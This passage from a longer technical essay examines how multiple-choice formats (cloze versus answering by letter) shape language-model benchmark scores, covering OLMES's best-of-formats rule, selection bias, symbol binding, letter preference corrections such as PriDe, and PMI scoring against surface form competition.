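If the two formats rank a pair of models differently, taking each model's higher score gives the same ranking as one of the formats. In the table below, a positive number means the first model leads. StableLM2-1.6B has 1.6 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B-0424 is the April 2024 version of Ai2's 7-billion-parameter model.

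| Models | Benchmark | By cloze | By letter | As reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2-1.6B and Falcon-7B | ARC-Challenge | −2.4 | +23.4 | +0.9 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 and Llama 2 7B | ARC-Challenge | −3.0 | +14.3 | +12.7 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 and Llama 2 13B | CommonsenseQA | −3.6 | +17.7 | +11.8 |

Falcon-7B beats StableLM2-1.6B by 49.7% to 47.3% in the cloze format. When the models answer by letter, StableLM2 scores 50.6% and Falcon does little better than random guessing. Reporting each model's higher score therefore puts StableLM2 ahead, 50.6% to 49.7%. This reversal is weak, because the reported lead amounts to about ten of the 1,172 questions and Falcon's cloze lead could also easily be due to chance.

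The CommonsenseQA case is harder to dismiss. Llama 2 13B leads by 3.6 points in the cloze format, which is about two standard errors even if the two models' mistakes are treated as independent. The reported scores instead put OLMo-7B-0424 ahead by 11.8 points. Llama scores 68.1% when answering by letter, far above the 20% expected by chance, so neither model needed the higher score to make up for a format it couldn't use.

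The rule changes the size of the differences between models much more than their order. On a single benchmark, a model that leads another in both formats also leads under the rule. Only three of the 105 pairs on ARC-Challenge change order relative to cloze: the two in the table, and Llama 3 8B with Mistral 7B, which both get letter scores.

### Averages over several benchmarks

Averages don't have the same protection. OLMo-7B-0424 and Llama 2 13B have the following averages over the ten OLMES benchmarks:

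| Model | All by letter | All by cloze | Average of the two | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.8 | 71.4 | 69.6 | 74.0 |
| Difference | +1.1 | −3.4 | −1.1 | +1.5 |

OLMo's reported lead over Llama is larger than its lead in either format alone. This can happen because the reported average uses each model's higher-scoring format on each benchmark, and OLMo gains more from this than Llama does. OLMo's reported average is 6.6 points above its average in its better single format, while Llama's is 2.6 points above.

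The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them:

max(L, C) = (L + C)/2 + |L − C|/2

Taking the higher score gives a model its average over both formats plus a bonus of half the gap between its two scores. Across the ten benchmarks, the gap between letter and cloze scores averages 14.1 points for OLMo and 8.8 for Llama, regardless of which score is higher. OLMo's average bonus is therefore about 2.6 points larger, which turns its deficit of 1.1 points in the two-format average into a lead of 1.5.

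OLMo trails Llama on six of the ten benchmarks in the reported scores. It leads on average because of CommonsenseQA (+11.8) and Social IQA (+10.2), and without those two it would trail by 0.8 points. On Social IQA, both models have letter scores, so the comparison doesn't mix formats, but Llama leads by 8.7 when both are scored by cloze.

### How much of the higher score is luck

A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so a model can score slightly higher or lower in a format by chance, which the examples so far have ignored. Picking the higher score favours the format in which the model was luckier, so the reported score tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

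Suppose a model is equally good in both formats. Let n be the number of questions and d the share that only one format gets right. The other questions, which both formats get right or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between the scores. The remaining d × n questions are each as likely to favour letters as cloze, so the difference has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √(d/n). For a roughly normal distribution, the average distance from zero is about 0.8 standard deviations. The higher score exceeds the average of the two by half that distance:

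overstatement ≈ 0.4 × √(d/n)

With d = 0.2 and n = 500, the size of OpenBookQA, the standard deviation is 2 points and the overstatement is 0.8 points. With the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the overstatement would be 0.15 points. The value of d is an assumption, and raising it to 0.5 would make both overstatements about 1.6 times as large.

If one format is truly better by a gap g, luck has less chance to decide the winner. Writing s for √(d/n), the reported score overstates the model's true accuracy in the chosen format by about

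0.4 × s × exp(−g²/(2s²))

When s is 2 points, the overstatement is 0.8 points if there is no true gap, 0.5 points if the true gap is 2 points, 0.1 if it is 4 points, and less than 0.01 if it is 6 points.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, give an exact example with nearly the same values. They study leaderboards, where the candidates are different models, but the mathematics is the same. Two candidates each attempt 500 tasks, succeed about half the time and make independent mistakes, so d is about 0.5. When their true accuracies are half a point apart, the winning score is 1.246 points too high on average. When they are 10 points apart, it is 0.0078 points too high.

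The gap between formats is usually large enough that luck in choosing the higher score matters little. In Gu and colleagues' results, the two scores are at least 4 points apart in 129 of the 150 combinations of model and benchmark. For Llama 2 13B on ARC-Challenge, luck adds almost nothing to the reported score, while that score hides a gap of 11.1 points. Luck matters most when a model with two nearly equal scores narrowly beats one that scores clearly higher in one format, because luck raises only the first model's score by much. Even then, it adds less than a point on most benchmarks of this size.

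Trying more formats increases the overstatement, but each additional format adds less. With s still at 2 points and all formats equally good, the overstatement rises from 0.8 points with two formats to 1.2 with three, 1.6 with five and 2.2 with ten. Formats that nearly always give the same answers add less, because d is small for them. For instance, trying a second length correction adds less than trying a new format.

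Xu and colleagues also show that, among equally good candidates, the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. They estimate the bias by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of the tasks and ranking the candidates again. They compared 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, with an estimated overstatement of 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

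But the correction is a poor fit for most format choices. In the example with a 10-point gap, it subtracts 0.18 points on average to remove a bias of less than 0.01. When one format is clearly better, it is better to leave the score uncorrected.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic search methods to find prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When they scored the best prompt on the same questions used to choose it, the result was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. Part of that excess comes from having picked a better prompt, because the reference is the expected score of a rule that spreads its choice over all the retained prompts.

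A comparison with another of their methods comes closer to isolating luck. That method repeatedly splits the questions, chooses a prompt on one part and scores it on the other. Reporting the best score on the same questions used to choose the prompt gave results 0.7 to 0.9 points higher in all four combinations of subject and search method. Some of that difference must come from the split method choosing prompts with fewer questions, so luck probably contributed even less.

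### Choosing the format on separate questions

An evaluator can remove this bias by choosing the format on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. Separate sets are needed even though choosing a format doesn't change the model's weights. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) attributes the bias to using the same data to select and to evaluate, whether or not anyone trains the model.

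Many benchmarks already have separate questions that could be used to choose the format. Lee and colleagues keep separate training, validation and test sets for all eight of their benchmarks, and take a new validation set from the training questions when the original one has to serve as the test set. Their version of ARC-Challenge has 299 validation questions and 1,172 test questions. An evaluator could run both formats on the validation questions, pick the better one, and run only that format on the test set. That would mean scoring 1,770 questions, counting each validation question twice, compared with 2,344 for running both formats on the whole test set.

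A small validation set will sometimes lead to the wrong format, but usually when the gap between formats is small. With d = 0.2 and a true gap of 4 points, choosing on 299 questions would give the worse format about 6% of the time. The average loss from wrong choices would be under half a point whatever the true gap, because wrong choices are rare when the gap is large and lose few points when it is small.

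Evidence from prompt selection also suggests that the number of questions matters. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) describes a test with 3,000 documents. The researchers used one half of the documents to choose, from several prompts, the one whose labels from the model agreed best with the reference labels. They then measured that prompt again on the other half, where it still beat the baseline in all 1,000 random splits. When they chose among 42 paraphrases of one prompt, the winner beat the original in 989 of 1,000 splits.

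With few labelled examples, selection is far less reliable. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), prompts chosen by cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time for most model sizes. In about 27% of cases, selection lowered accuracy by around 13%. Choosing a format should be easier, since there are only two candidates and their scores are often far apart, but five demonstrations would not be enough.

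Choosing each model's format on separate questions from those used to score it would remove selection bias, but that is the smaller problem. Llama 2 13B would almost certainly still get a letter score on ARC-Challenge, and Llama 2 7B would probably still get a cloze score, so the difference between them would still mix the two formats.

### When the higher score is the right one

Someone who plans to use a model for one task and can choose the format has good reason to want the higher score. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argue in *State of What Art?* that how evaluators combine results from several prompts should depend on how the results will be used. For a developer building a model into one application with a fixed prompt, they recommend the score of the best prompt, checked on new examples. For the developers of a language model, who want to know how well it performs when the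 wording varies, they recommend the average. For choosing a model to serve many applications, they multiply the best score by one minus the difference between the best and average scores, which penalises models that need the right prompt to do well.

The same reasoning applies to formats. Suppose a company wants to sort customer messages into five departments. If it has access to the model's probabilities and some labelled messages, it can try both formats and keep the better one. If its task resembled ARC-Challenge, moving from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B would raise its accuracy by about 13.1 points. Whether the gain came from knowledge or from skill at answering with option letters would not matter to the company.

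The argument is weaker when the user can't choose the format. A person who asks a chatbot an open question has no list of options, and the chatbot won't compare the probabilities of four prepared answers. The argument is also weaker for an average over ten benchmarks, which represents a user who tests both formats on every task. A user who tuned everything would also try different normalisations, but OLMES sets the normalisation in advance. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3 8B's reported score is 73.9%, from answering with letters. Its cloze score is 69.9% with the prescribed PMI correction but 74.2% with per-character normalisation, so full tuning would have raised its score and changed its format to cloze.

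Best scores can also be misleading about how a model will perform for people who don't tune their prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 16 instruction-tuned models with many rewordings of the same instructions. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place at 74% with their best wordings, but averaged 17% and 15% over all wordings.

Luck is a bigger concern in that study than with two formats, because it tested about 240 wordings per task on this set of simple language tasks, using 100 examples for each wording. If all 240 were equally good and d were 0.2, luck alone would add almost 9 points to the best score, even with the same 100 examples each time. The wordings clearly weren't equally good, so the real figure must be lower, but with this much room for luck, the advice to check the winner on new examples matters much more there.

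Gu and colleagues also want to avoid scoring weak models at chance, and the rule does this well when both models being compared are weak. On ARC-Challenge, eight of the 15 models score near chance by letter, between 24.1% and 28.1%, and their order means little. By cloze, the same eight range from 31.4% to 49.7%. The rule gives all eight their cloze scores, so comparisons among them use a single format and reflect real differences.

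This defence is less convincing when one model is weak and the other is strong. Llama 2 13B's reported lead over Falcon-7B is 17.6 points, but it is 6.5 when both are scored by cloze and 40.1 when both are scored by letter. Since Falcon can't answer by letter, an evaluator who wants to compare the two models' knowledge could use cloze for both. The defence doesn't apply at all to Llama 2 7B, whose 52.6% by letter is more than twice the chance level.

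Cloze separates models less well at the top of the range, where Llama 3 70B leads Llama 2 13B by 26.4 points when scored by letter but only 12.8 when scored by cloze. Taking the higher score deals with this by using cloze scores for weaker models and letter scores for stronger ones, but a point on one scale isn't equivalent to a point on the other.

Evaluators can report results that serve more than one use. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, uses the best score over several prompts, the average, and the combined measure that Mizrahi and colleagues proposed. With two formats, evaluators only need to publish the letter and cloze scores, and readers can work out the higher score, the average and the format gap. OLMES already requires both runs, so reporting both scores would take no extra computation.

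## Answering by letter: why some models lose points

On ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 13B leads Llama 2 7B by 14.7 points when both answer by letter and by 2.0 when both answer by cloze. To decide which gap better reflects what the models know, we need some idea of what answering by letter requires besides knowledge.

### From the options to a letter

In the question about the Earth's core, iron is option B. To get the point by letter, a model has to do four things:

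1. Read the four options in the prompt. If it fails to use them, changing the options hardly changes its choice.
2. Judge them and favour iron. A model that wrongly favours magma will pick magma wherever it stands in the list, so its answers are consistent but wrong, and its cloze score is probably low too.
3. Connect iron with the label next to it. If this fails, the choice doesn't follow iron when iron moves from B to D, and accuracy stays near chance even on easy questions.
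4. Produce that label. A general liking for A may outweigh a weak preference for B, or most of the probability may go to tokens that aren't labels at all. The second fault costs nothing when the evaluator compares only the four labels, but it does under HELM's program.

A network doesn't have to carry out these steps separately or in this order. The list still helps classify errors, because the cloze format requires only some version of the second step.

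The eight OLMES models that score near chance by letter on ARC-Challenge are a clear case of failure outside that step. Their letter scores stay at chance on easier questions, where they should rise if difficulty were the problem. On ARC-Easy, Gu and colleagues measured the same eight at 24.0% to 27.5% by letter and 63.4% to 80.6% by cloze. Their letter scores are also at chance on CommonsenseQA, which has five options: they score 17.9% to 21.0% by letter and 50.9% to 73.4% by cloze. Size alone doesn't explain this, because five of the eight have about seven billion parameters, while StableLM2-1.6B gets 69.6% by letter on ARC-Easy.

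### Does the choice follow the option?

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, named the third step symbol binding and proposed a way to measure it. In their example, GPT-3 chose A from a list of pizza, a lollipop and French beans, in that order. When they reversed the list, it chose A again, which now meant French beans.

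Their measure, the proportion of plurality agreement (PPA), extends this test to every possible order. Four options can stand in 24 orders. The evaluator asks the question in all of them and notes which option, not which letter, the model picks each time:

PPA = orders in which the model picks its most frequent choice / all orders

If a model picks iron in 18 of the 24 orders, its PPA on that question is 75%. The evaluator then averages PPA over all the questions. PPA doesn't depend on the answer key, so a model can have a perfect PPA and get every question wrong.

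With four options, 25% is the lowest possible PPA, although Robinson and colleagues give it as the random baseline. A model that always answers A picks each option in exactly six of the 24 orders and gets 25%. A model that guessed at random each time would get roughly 35%, because one option would usually come out ahead by luck. A PPA very close to 25% therefore suggests that a model is sticking to one letter, or one place in the list, rather than guessing at random.

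They tested seven models on 100 OpenBookQA questions. GPT-2, CodeParrot (a version of GPT-2 with further training on code) and the smaller of two InstructGPT models all scored close to 25%. Codex and the larger InstructGPT model were by far the most consistent. OpenAI had made both by training GPT-3 further, Codex on code and InstructGPT on following instructions. GPT-3 scored about half as high as those two, but still above Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a slightly larger model from AI21 Labs. Demonstrations made the models more consistent, especially GPT-3.

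Accuracy followed the same pattern. For cloze, the table below uses whichever of three normalisations gave the model its best score.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, cloze / letter | InstructGPT (larger), cloze / letter | Codex, cloze / letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4 / 41.4 | 58.4 / 77.4 | 65.6 / 83.0 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 76.4 / 70.8 | 82.4 / 97.6 | 84.0 / 97.4 |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 57.2 / 50.2 | 66.8 / 89.6 | 67.0 / 89.2 |

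The comparison of GPT-3 with Codex is the most informative, because Codex is a version of GPT-3 trained further on code. On OpenBookQA, the extra training raised the cloze score by 8.2 points and the letter score by 41.6. The larger gain more likely came from learning to connect names with contents, which code does constantly in dictionaries and numbered lists, than from learning that much elementary science. Training on code can't be enough, though, or CodeParrot would have improved too. An evaluator who reported each model's higher score would put Codex 25.6 points ahead of GPT-3, a figure that mixes the two gains.

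PPA is an imperfect measure of binding, since a model can score low partly because it doesn't know the answer. If it finds iron and magma almost equally plausible, even a slight effect of option order can switch its choice back and forth, although it connects options and letters perfectly well.

### A liking for certain letters

A model can also lose points in the fourth step. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. In one experiment they moved the right answer to the same letter in every MMLU question, without demonstrations:

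| Model | Original order | All right answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA-30B's score varies by 27 points depending on which letter the right answers are placed at. When they are all at A, it beats GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leads it by 14.1 points in the original order. On 1,000 questions with the right answers spread evenly across the letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%.

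Zheng and colleagues summarise such a preference by computing a model's accuracy separately for the questions whose right answer is A, B, C and D, then taking the standard deviation of the four figures. A standard deviation of zero means the model does equally well whichever letter is right.

The preference might be for the token "A" or for whichever option comes first. The first option is normally labelled "A", so Zheng and colleagues ran two tests to separate these explanations. They first shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. If GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured positions in the list, its accuracy should then have evened out across the letters, but the spread on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 5.1 points. They then removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option, and the spread fell to 1.0. Both results suggest that the preference is for the letters.

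Across all 20 models, removing the labels reduced the average spread by 5.1 to 6.4 points, depending on the benchmark. This drop is harder to attribute to the labels alone than the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because for the other 19 models the evaluators also had to switch from scoring letters to scoring the text of the options, as in the hybrid format. There were exceptions, such as Llama 2 13B, whose spread on MMLU rose from 7.5 to 9.6. This suggests that the model was biased toward certain letters and certain positions, and that the two biases had partly cancelled out.

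There is no simple explanation for these preferences either. Models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data, favour different letters, so the frequency of each letter in the training data can't be the whole explanation. Five demonstrations usually weaken a preference but can also change it. For example, LLaMA-30B avoids C without demonstrations and favours it with them. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and to consider them fairly didn't help (the spread rose from 5.5 to 6.1).

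### Correcting for the preference

The thorough remedy is to ask each question four times, rotating the options so that each one appears once under every letter, and to average the probabilities each option receives. This quadruples the cost. Zheng and colleagues propose a cheaper method, PriDe, which assumes that a model's probability for a letter is the product of two independent parts:

P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option shown there

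Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over the four rotations, each option appears once under each letter, so the belief part adds up to the same total for A, B, C and D. Any difference between the letters' average log-probabilities must then be the preference, which can be found without an answer key.

In an invented example with two options, iron at A and basalt at B, a model gives A 86% and B 14%, odds of about 6 to 1. With the options swapped, it gives A 60% and B 40%, odds of 1.5 to 1, so it answers A both times. The geometric mean of 6 and 1.5 is 3, so the model favours the letter A by 3 to 1. Dividing both odds by 3 leaves the model favouring A by 2 to 1 in the first order and B by 2 to 1 in the second, which is iron in both cases.

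PriDe estimates a model's preference for certain answer letters from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and applies the average to the rest. Asking 5% of the questions four times and the others once takes 1.15 times as many queries as a normal run.

In a weak model such as Falcon-7B, letter preference seems to explain only a small part of the low accuracy on ARC-Challenge. Without demonstrations, Falcon's spread was 29.2 points and its accuracy 24.9%. PriDe nearly removed the preference, cutting the spread to 3.9 points, but accuracy rose only to 27.8%. If Falcon had been linking options to letters correctly and the preference had been hiding its right answers, accuracy should have risen much more. The main failure therefore seems to be in the binding between options and letters. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) similarly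 proposes that models trained on multiple-choice questions fall back on a preferred letter because they link options to letters only weakly.

The table below shows ARC-Challenge scores for the two corrections with five demonstrations. The cloze scores in the last column come from Gu and colleagues, who used different prompts, so comparisons with them are rough.

| Model | Letter, uncorrected | PriDe | Average of four rotations | Cloze (OLMES) |
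|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.5 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.0 | 57.5 | 61.8 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 66.8 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 56.2 |

Even with the full correction, Falcon's letter score stays well below its cloze score, but Llama 2 7B's letter score could become the higher of its two. OLMES reports the cloze score for that model because its letter score is 1.6 points lower, and averaging over rotations added 5.8 points in Zheng and colleagues' test. The best-of-formats rule can't correct this moderate bias. If the gains carried over to OLMES, it would report letter scores for both Llama models, and the larger one's lead would shrink only slightly, from 13.1 points to about 12.

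Preference for a particular letter probably accounts for only part of the 5.8 points, because averaging four runs also smooths out other effects of answer order. PriDe, which removes only a constant preference, added just 1.5 points. Across all 20 models, the average gain on ARC-Challenge was 0.7 points from PriDe and 4.5 from rotation. A fixed preference seems to lower most models' scores by only about a point on a benchmark with evenly spread answers, although it makes a model look very unreliable when all the correct answers are moved to D.

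Removing the letter labels can help even models that are able to use them. With five demonstrations, all 20 models scored higher on CommonsenseQA when Zheng and colleagues removed the labels, including Llama 2 70B (from 77.9% to 79.8%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (from 79.6% to 82.1%). Without demonstrations, removing the labels lowered the average by 7.0 points, and Zheng and colleagues advise against it.

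### Where the network chooses the letter

These experiments infer the steps from a model's answers. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, looked for them inside three models: OLMo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A model of this kind processes text through a stack of layers (32 in OLMo), and each layer passes on a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. To find the layer at which the choice of letter appears, they used a method called activation patching:

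1. Run the model on a question whose right answer is at A, and check that it answers A.
2. Run it on the same question with the right answer at B, check that it answers B, and save the hidden state of the last token after each layer.
3. Repeat the first run, but after one layer replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one.
4. See whether the answer changes from A to B, then repeat for every other layer.

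In OLMo, replacing the state at an early layer had no lasting effect, because the later layers still read the answer from the original prompt. Replacing it at layer 24 switched the answer to B, and later layers did not reverse it. Layer 24 was decisive on both HellaSwag and a much easier task.

A second method, vocabulary projection, converts the hidden state after each layer into token probabilities, as if the model stopped there. The chosen letter's probability rose most at layers 26 and 29, so OLMo seems to select an answer slightly before it represents that answer as a letter. A few attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier in the text, are responsible for most of this process. One head accounted for the effect at layer 24, and in any layer only one to four of the 32 heads noticeably changed the letters' scores. The other main component of each layer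 raised the scores of all four letters without separating them much.

When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, OLMo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only in their late layers (layer 29 in OLMo). OLMo may first pick a position in the list and then look up the label there. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) likewise describes multiple-choice answering as a two-stage computation. A two-stage process would explain why some models that do well with A to D do worse with unusual labels.

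Patching needs a pair of correct answers to compare, so these results describe how the process works when it succeeds. They can't show which step fails when a model answers incorrectly.

### A test that requires no knowledge

Wiegreffe and colleagues built a task called Colors. A typical question reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and has four lettered colours as options. The prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to find the matching option and give its letter. Every model in the study got 100% when it could write the colour instead, so any errors when answering by letter must come from the format.

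The Colors test has 105 questions, each asked with the right answer in each of the four positions and with three sets of labels (A to D, 1 to 4, and Q, Z, R, X). A model that always gives the same letter gets 25%. Many of the models got perfect or nearly perfect scores even on their worst label set, but scored far lower on MMLU and HellaSwag. Most of the points those models lost on the real benchmarks were probably due to the difficulty of the questions. OLMo 7B, a base model, went from near chance to almost 100% on Colors within a short stretch of its training, while it still did badly on the harder benchmarks.

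Colors avoids the weakness of PPA, because the model has no doubt about the right answer. But it can make binding look more secure than it is on other benchmarks. Even the fully trained OLMo, which has mastered Colors, separates the letters by only small margins on harder benchmarks, including on questions it gets right, so a slight preference for one letter can change its answer. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that applying PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence.

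### Teaching the format before the test

OLMES uses cloze for checkpoints, the versions of a model saved partway through training, until the model can answer by letter. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, instead train each checkpoint briefly on a separate set of multiple-choice questions and then test it by letter. The training made the models better at answering multiple-choice questions on all but one of the test sets.

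The method keeps every checkpoint on the same scale, so a developer never has to compare a cloze score with a letter score. It also supports the idea that weak models lose points when answering by letter because they lack a skill rather than knowledge, as long as the extra questions don't also teach the subject of the test. Its drawback is that the developer scores a slightly different model from the one in training. If some checkpoints learn the format more easily than others, part of the difference between their scores will still reflect the format.

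### Do newer models still have the problem?

Robinson and colleagues' results are now out of date, and the newest models in Zheng and colleagues' tables are from 2023. The Colors results, from models released in 2024, suggest that by then even small models could often match letters to answers reliably on easy questions. Qwen 2.5 1.5B still showed a trace of the old letter preferences, favouring A in its middle layers before later layers corrected it.

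Evaluators were still checking for symbol binding in 2025. *CodeReviewQA* (2025), a benchmark on understanding comments about computer code, lists 72 models of up to 72 billion parameters. It requires models to have a good PPA, so that a wrong letter means a wrong judgement about the code. It also requires strong results on benchmarks such as MMLU, so its designers evidently didn't take a high MMLU score as proof of symbol binding.

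The strongest commercial models usually write out an answer, often after reasoning at length, so a bias in the first token's probabilities may not affect their scores. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that when evaluators judge instruction-tuned models by what they write, the models are more robust than their first-token probabilities suggest. Yet prompting GPT-3.5 Turbo to think step by step reduced its spread only from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU and not at all on ARC-Challenge. That was a 2023 chatbot, though, and models trained to reason may behave differently. None of these figures measures letter preference in a model released in 2026.

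On the older benchmarks, a strong model can lose only a few points by answering by letter. Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 base model, already scores 95.5% by letter on ARC-Challenge, so the format could account for at most 4.5 lost points. The loss could be larger on a harder benchmark. An evaluator can check for the problem by rotating the answer options on a few hundred questions.

### Strong models that still do better by cloze

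Poor symbol binding explains low letter scores in models that score low by letter on every benchmark, but not in models that answer well by letter on one benchmark and lose points by letter on another. OLMo-7B-0424 scores 85.8% by letter on CommonsenseQA, which has five options, so it can bind letters to options. But on HellaSwag, which has four options, it scores 50.0% by letter and 80.1% by cloze. Mistral 7B gets 90.8% by letter on ARC-Easy, but on WinoGrande it gets 59.8% by letter and 77.9% by cloze.

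Codex, one of the two best binders in Robinson and colleagues' study, scored higher by cloze than by letter on four of their 20 datasets when given demonstrations. The largest difference was on RiddleSense, where it scored 91.3% by cloze and 83.9% by letter. Robinson and colleagues point out that RiddleSense answers are often single words, so their length and wording distort the cloze score less. That could explain why cloze does as well as letters on such questions, but it hardly explains a 7.4-point lead.

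Binding might be harder when the options are long, as Robinson and colleagues suggest for PIQA, and HellaSwag's endings are whole sentences. Alternatively, a model might bind well but evaluate the endings less accurately when they appear in a list than when it computes each one's probability as a continuation. PPA could help separate these explanations. A model that picks the same wrong ending in almost every order is evaluating the endings badly, while one whose choice changes with the order either binds weakly or rates some endings about equally.

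Gu and colleagues note that HellaSwag and WinoGrande in the cloze format are almost exactly the task base models train on, which is finding the most natural continuation of a text. If so, at least part of the gap comes from an advantage in the cloze format rather than a fault in the letter format. The advantage shrinks as models improve. Llama 3 70B scores 89.1% by letter and 89.5% by cloze on HellaSwag, and Qwen2.5-72B does best by letter on all ten OLMES benchmarks, with 97.5% on HellaSwag.

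## Scoring the answer's text and seeing the other options

A model can also lose points in the cloze format for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. It gets credit only for the exact words of the listed answer, and it never sees the other options. The letter format removes both problems, but seeing the options can help a model that doesn't know the subject.

### The right idea in other words

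A language model spreads its probability over every string it could write, including many that mean the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a CommonsenseQA item that asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but even a model that can answer the question would be more likely to write "bathtub". The probabilities of all possible strings add up to one, so any probability given to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath", a loss called surface form competition.

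Suppose a model gives 30% to "bathtub", 20% to "bath" and 8% to "tub", none of which is a listed option. It has put 58% of its probability on the right idea, but none of that counts toward the score. The table gives invented probabilities for the listed options, first after the question and then after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:".

| Option | After the question | After the neutral phrase | Ratio | PMI (log of the ratio) |
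|---|---|---|---|---|
| whirlpool bath | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 2,000 | 7.6 |
| puddle | 0.6% | 0.02% | 30 | 3.4 |
| cup | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5 | 1.6 |
| coffee cup | 0.02% | 0.01% | 2 | 0.7 |

The puddle has the highest raw probability, because "whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase with common synonyms. Scoring by PMI selects the whirlpool bath instead, because the question makes that phrase 2,000 times more likely.

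Holtzman and colleagues recommend making this correction with a neutral phrase suited to each task, rather than using "Answer:" for every task. They tested it on 16 sets of questions with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Depending on the model, PMI gave the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the sets. The results below are for the largest GPT-3 model without demonstrations. The "Answer alone" column shows the accuracy when the evaluator leaves out the question and picks whichever option is most probable after the neutral phrase.

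| Benchmark | Answer alone | No correction | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The first column partly explains the rest. On OpenBookQA, the option with the highest usual probability is right only 10.6% of the time, far less often than a random guess. The right answers there tend to be rare or long phrases, so including each phrase's usual probability in the score hurts accuracy, and PMI removes it. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the option with the highest usual probability is right more often than chance, and PMI discards this information. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the right answers in ARC-Easy.

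### Is competition between wordings really the cause?

A gain from PMI doesn't prove that synonyms were the problem, since PMI corrects for rare phrases whether or not they have synonyms. Holtzman and colleagues therefore tried to remove competition from synonyms in COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the flipped version, the evaluator puts each option in the prompt, as in "It was 3 AM so", and scores the words "the bar closed". The scored text is the same for both options, so neither can lose probability to its own synonyms.

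On this one item, the flip worked as intended. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to about −20, although the two mean nearly the same thing. In the flipped version, the log-probability was about −12 with either wording.

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that surface form competition is the main reason uncorrected scores are lower than PMI scores. Their results for all of COPA support this only weakly. Averaged over the eight models, the uncorrected score was 71.9% on the original questions and 72.7% on the flipped ones, while PMI scored 74.8% on the original questions. Flipping therefore recovered about a quarter of PMI's advantage, and for the largest model it lowered the score from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the flipped sentences are less natural. That may be true, but if so, we can't tell from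 this test how much of the loss came from competing wordings.

In their 2023 paper, Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a way to measure the competition directly. Nobody can list every synonym of an answer, but an evaluator can add up the probabilities of the listed options. Whatever remains is the most that synonyms could have taken. If "whirlpool bath" has 55% and "puddle" has 35%, only 10% remains. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the puddle would reach only 45% and still lose. In general, competition can't have changed the model's choice when

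1 − (sum over the listed options) < P(first choice) − P(second choice)

In the invented example above, the listed options add up to 1.3%, so the bound rules nothing out.

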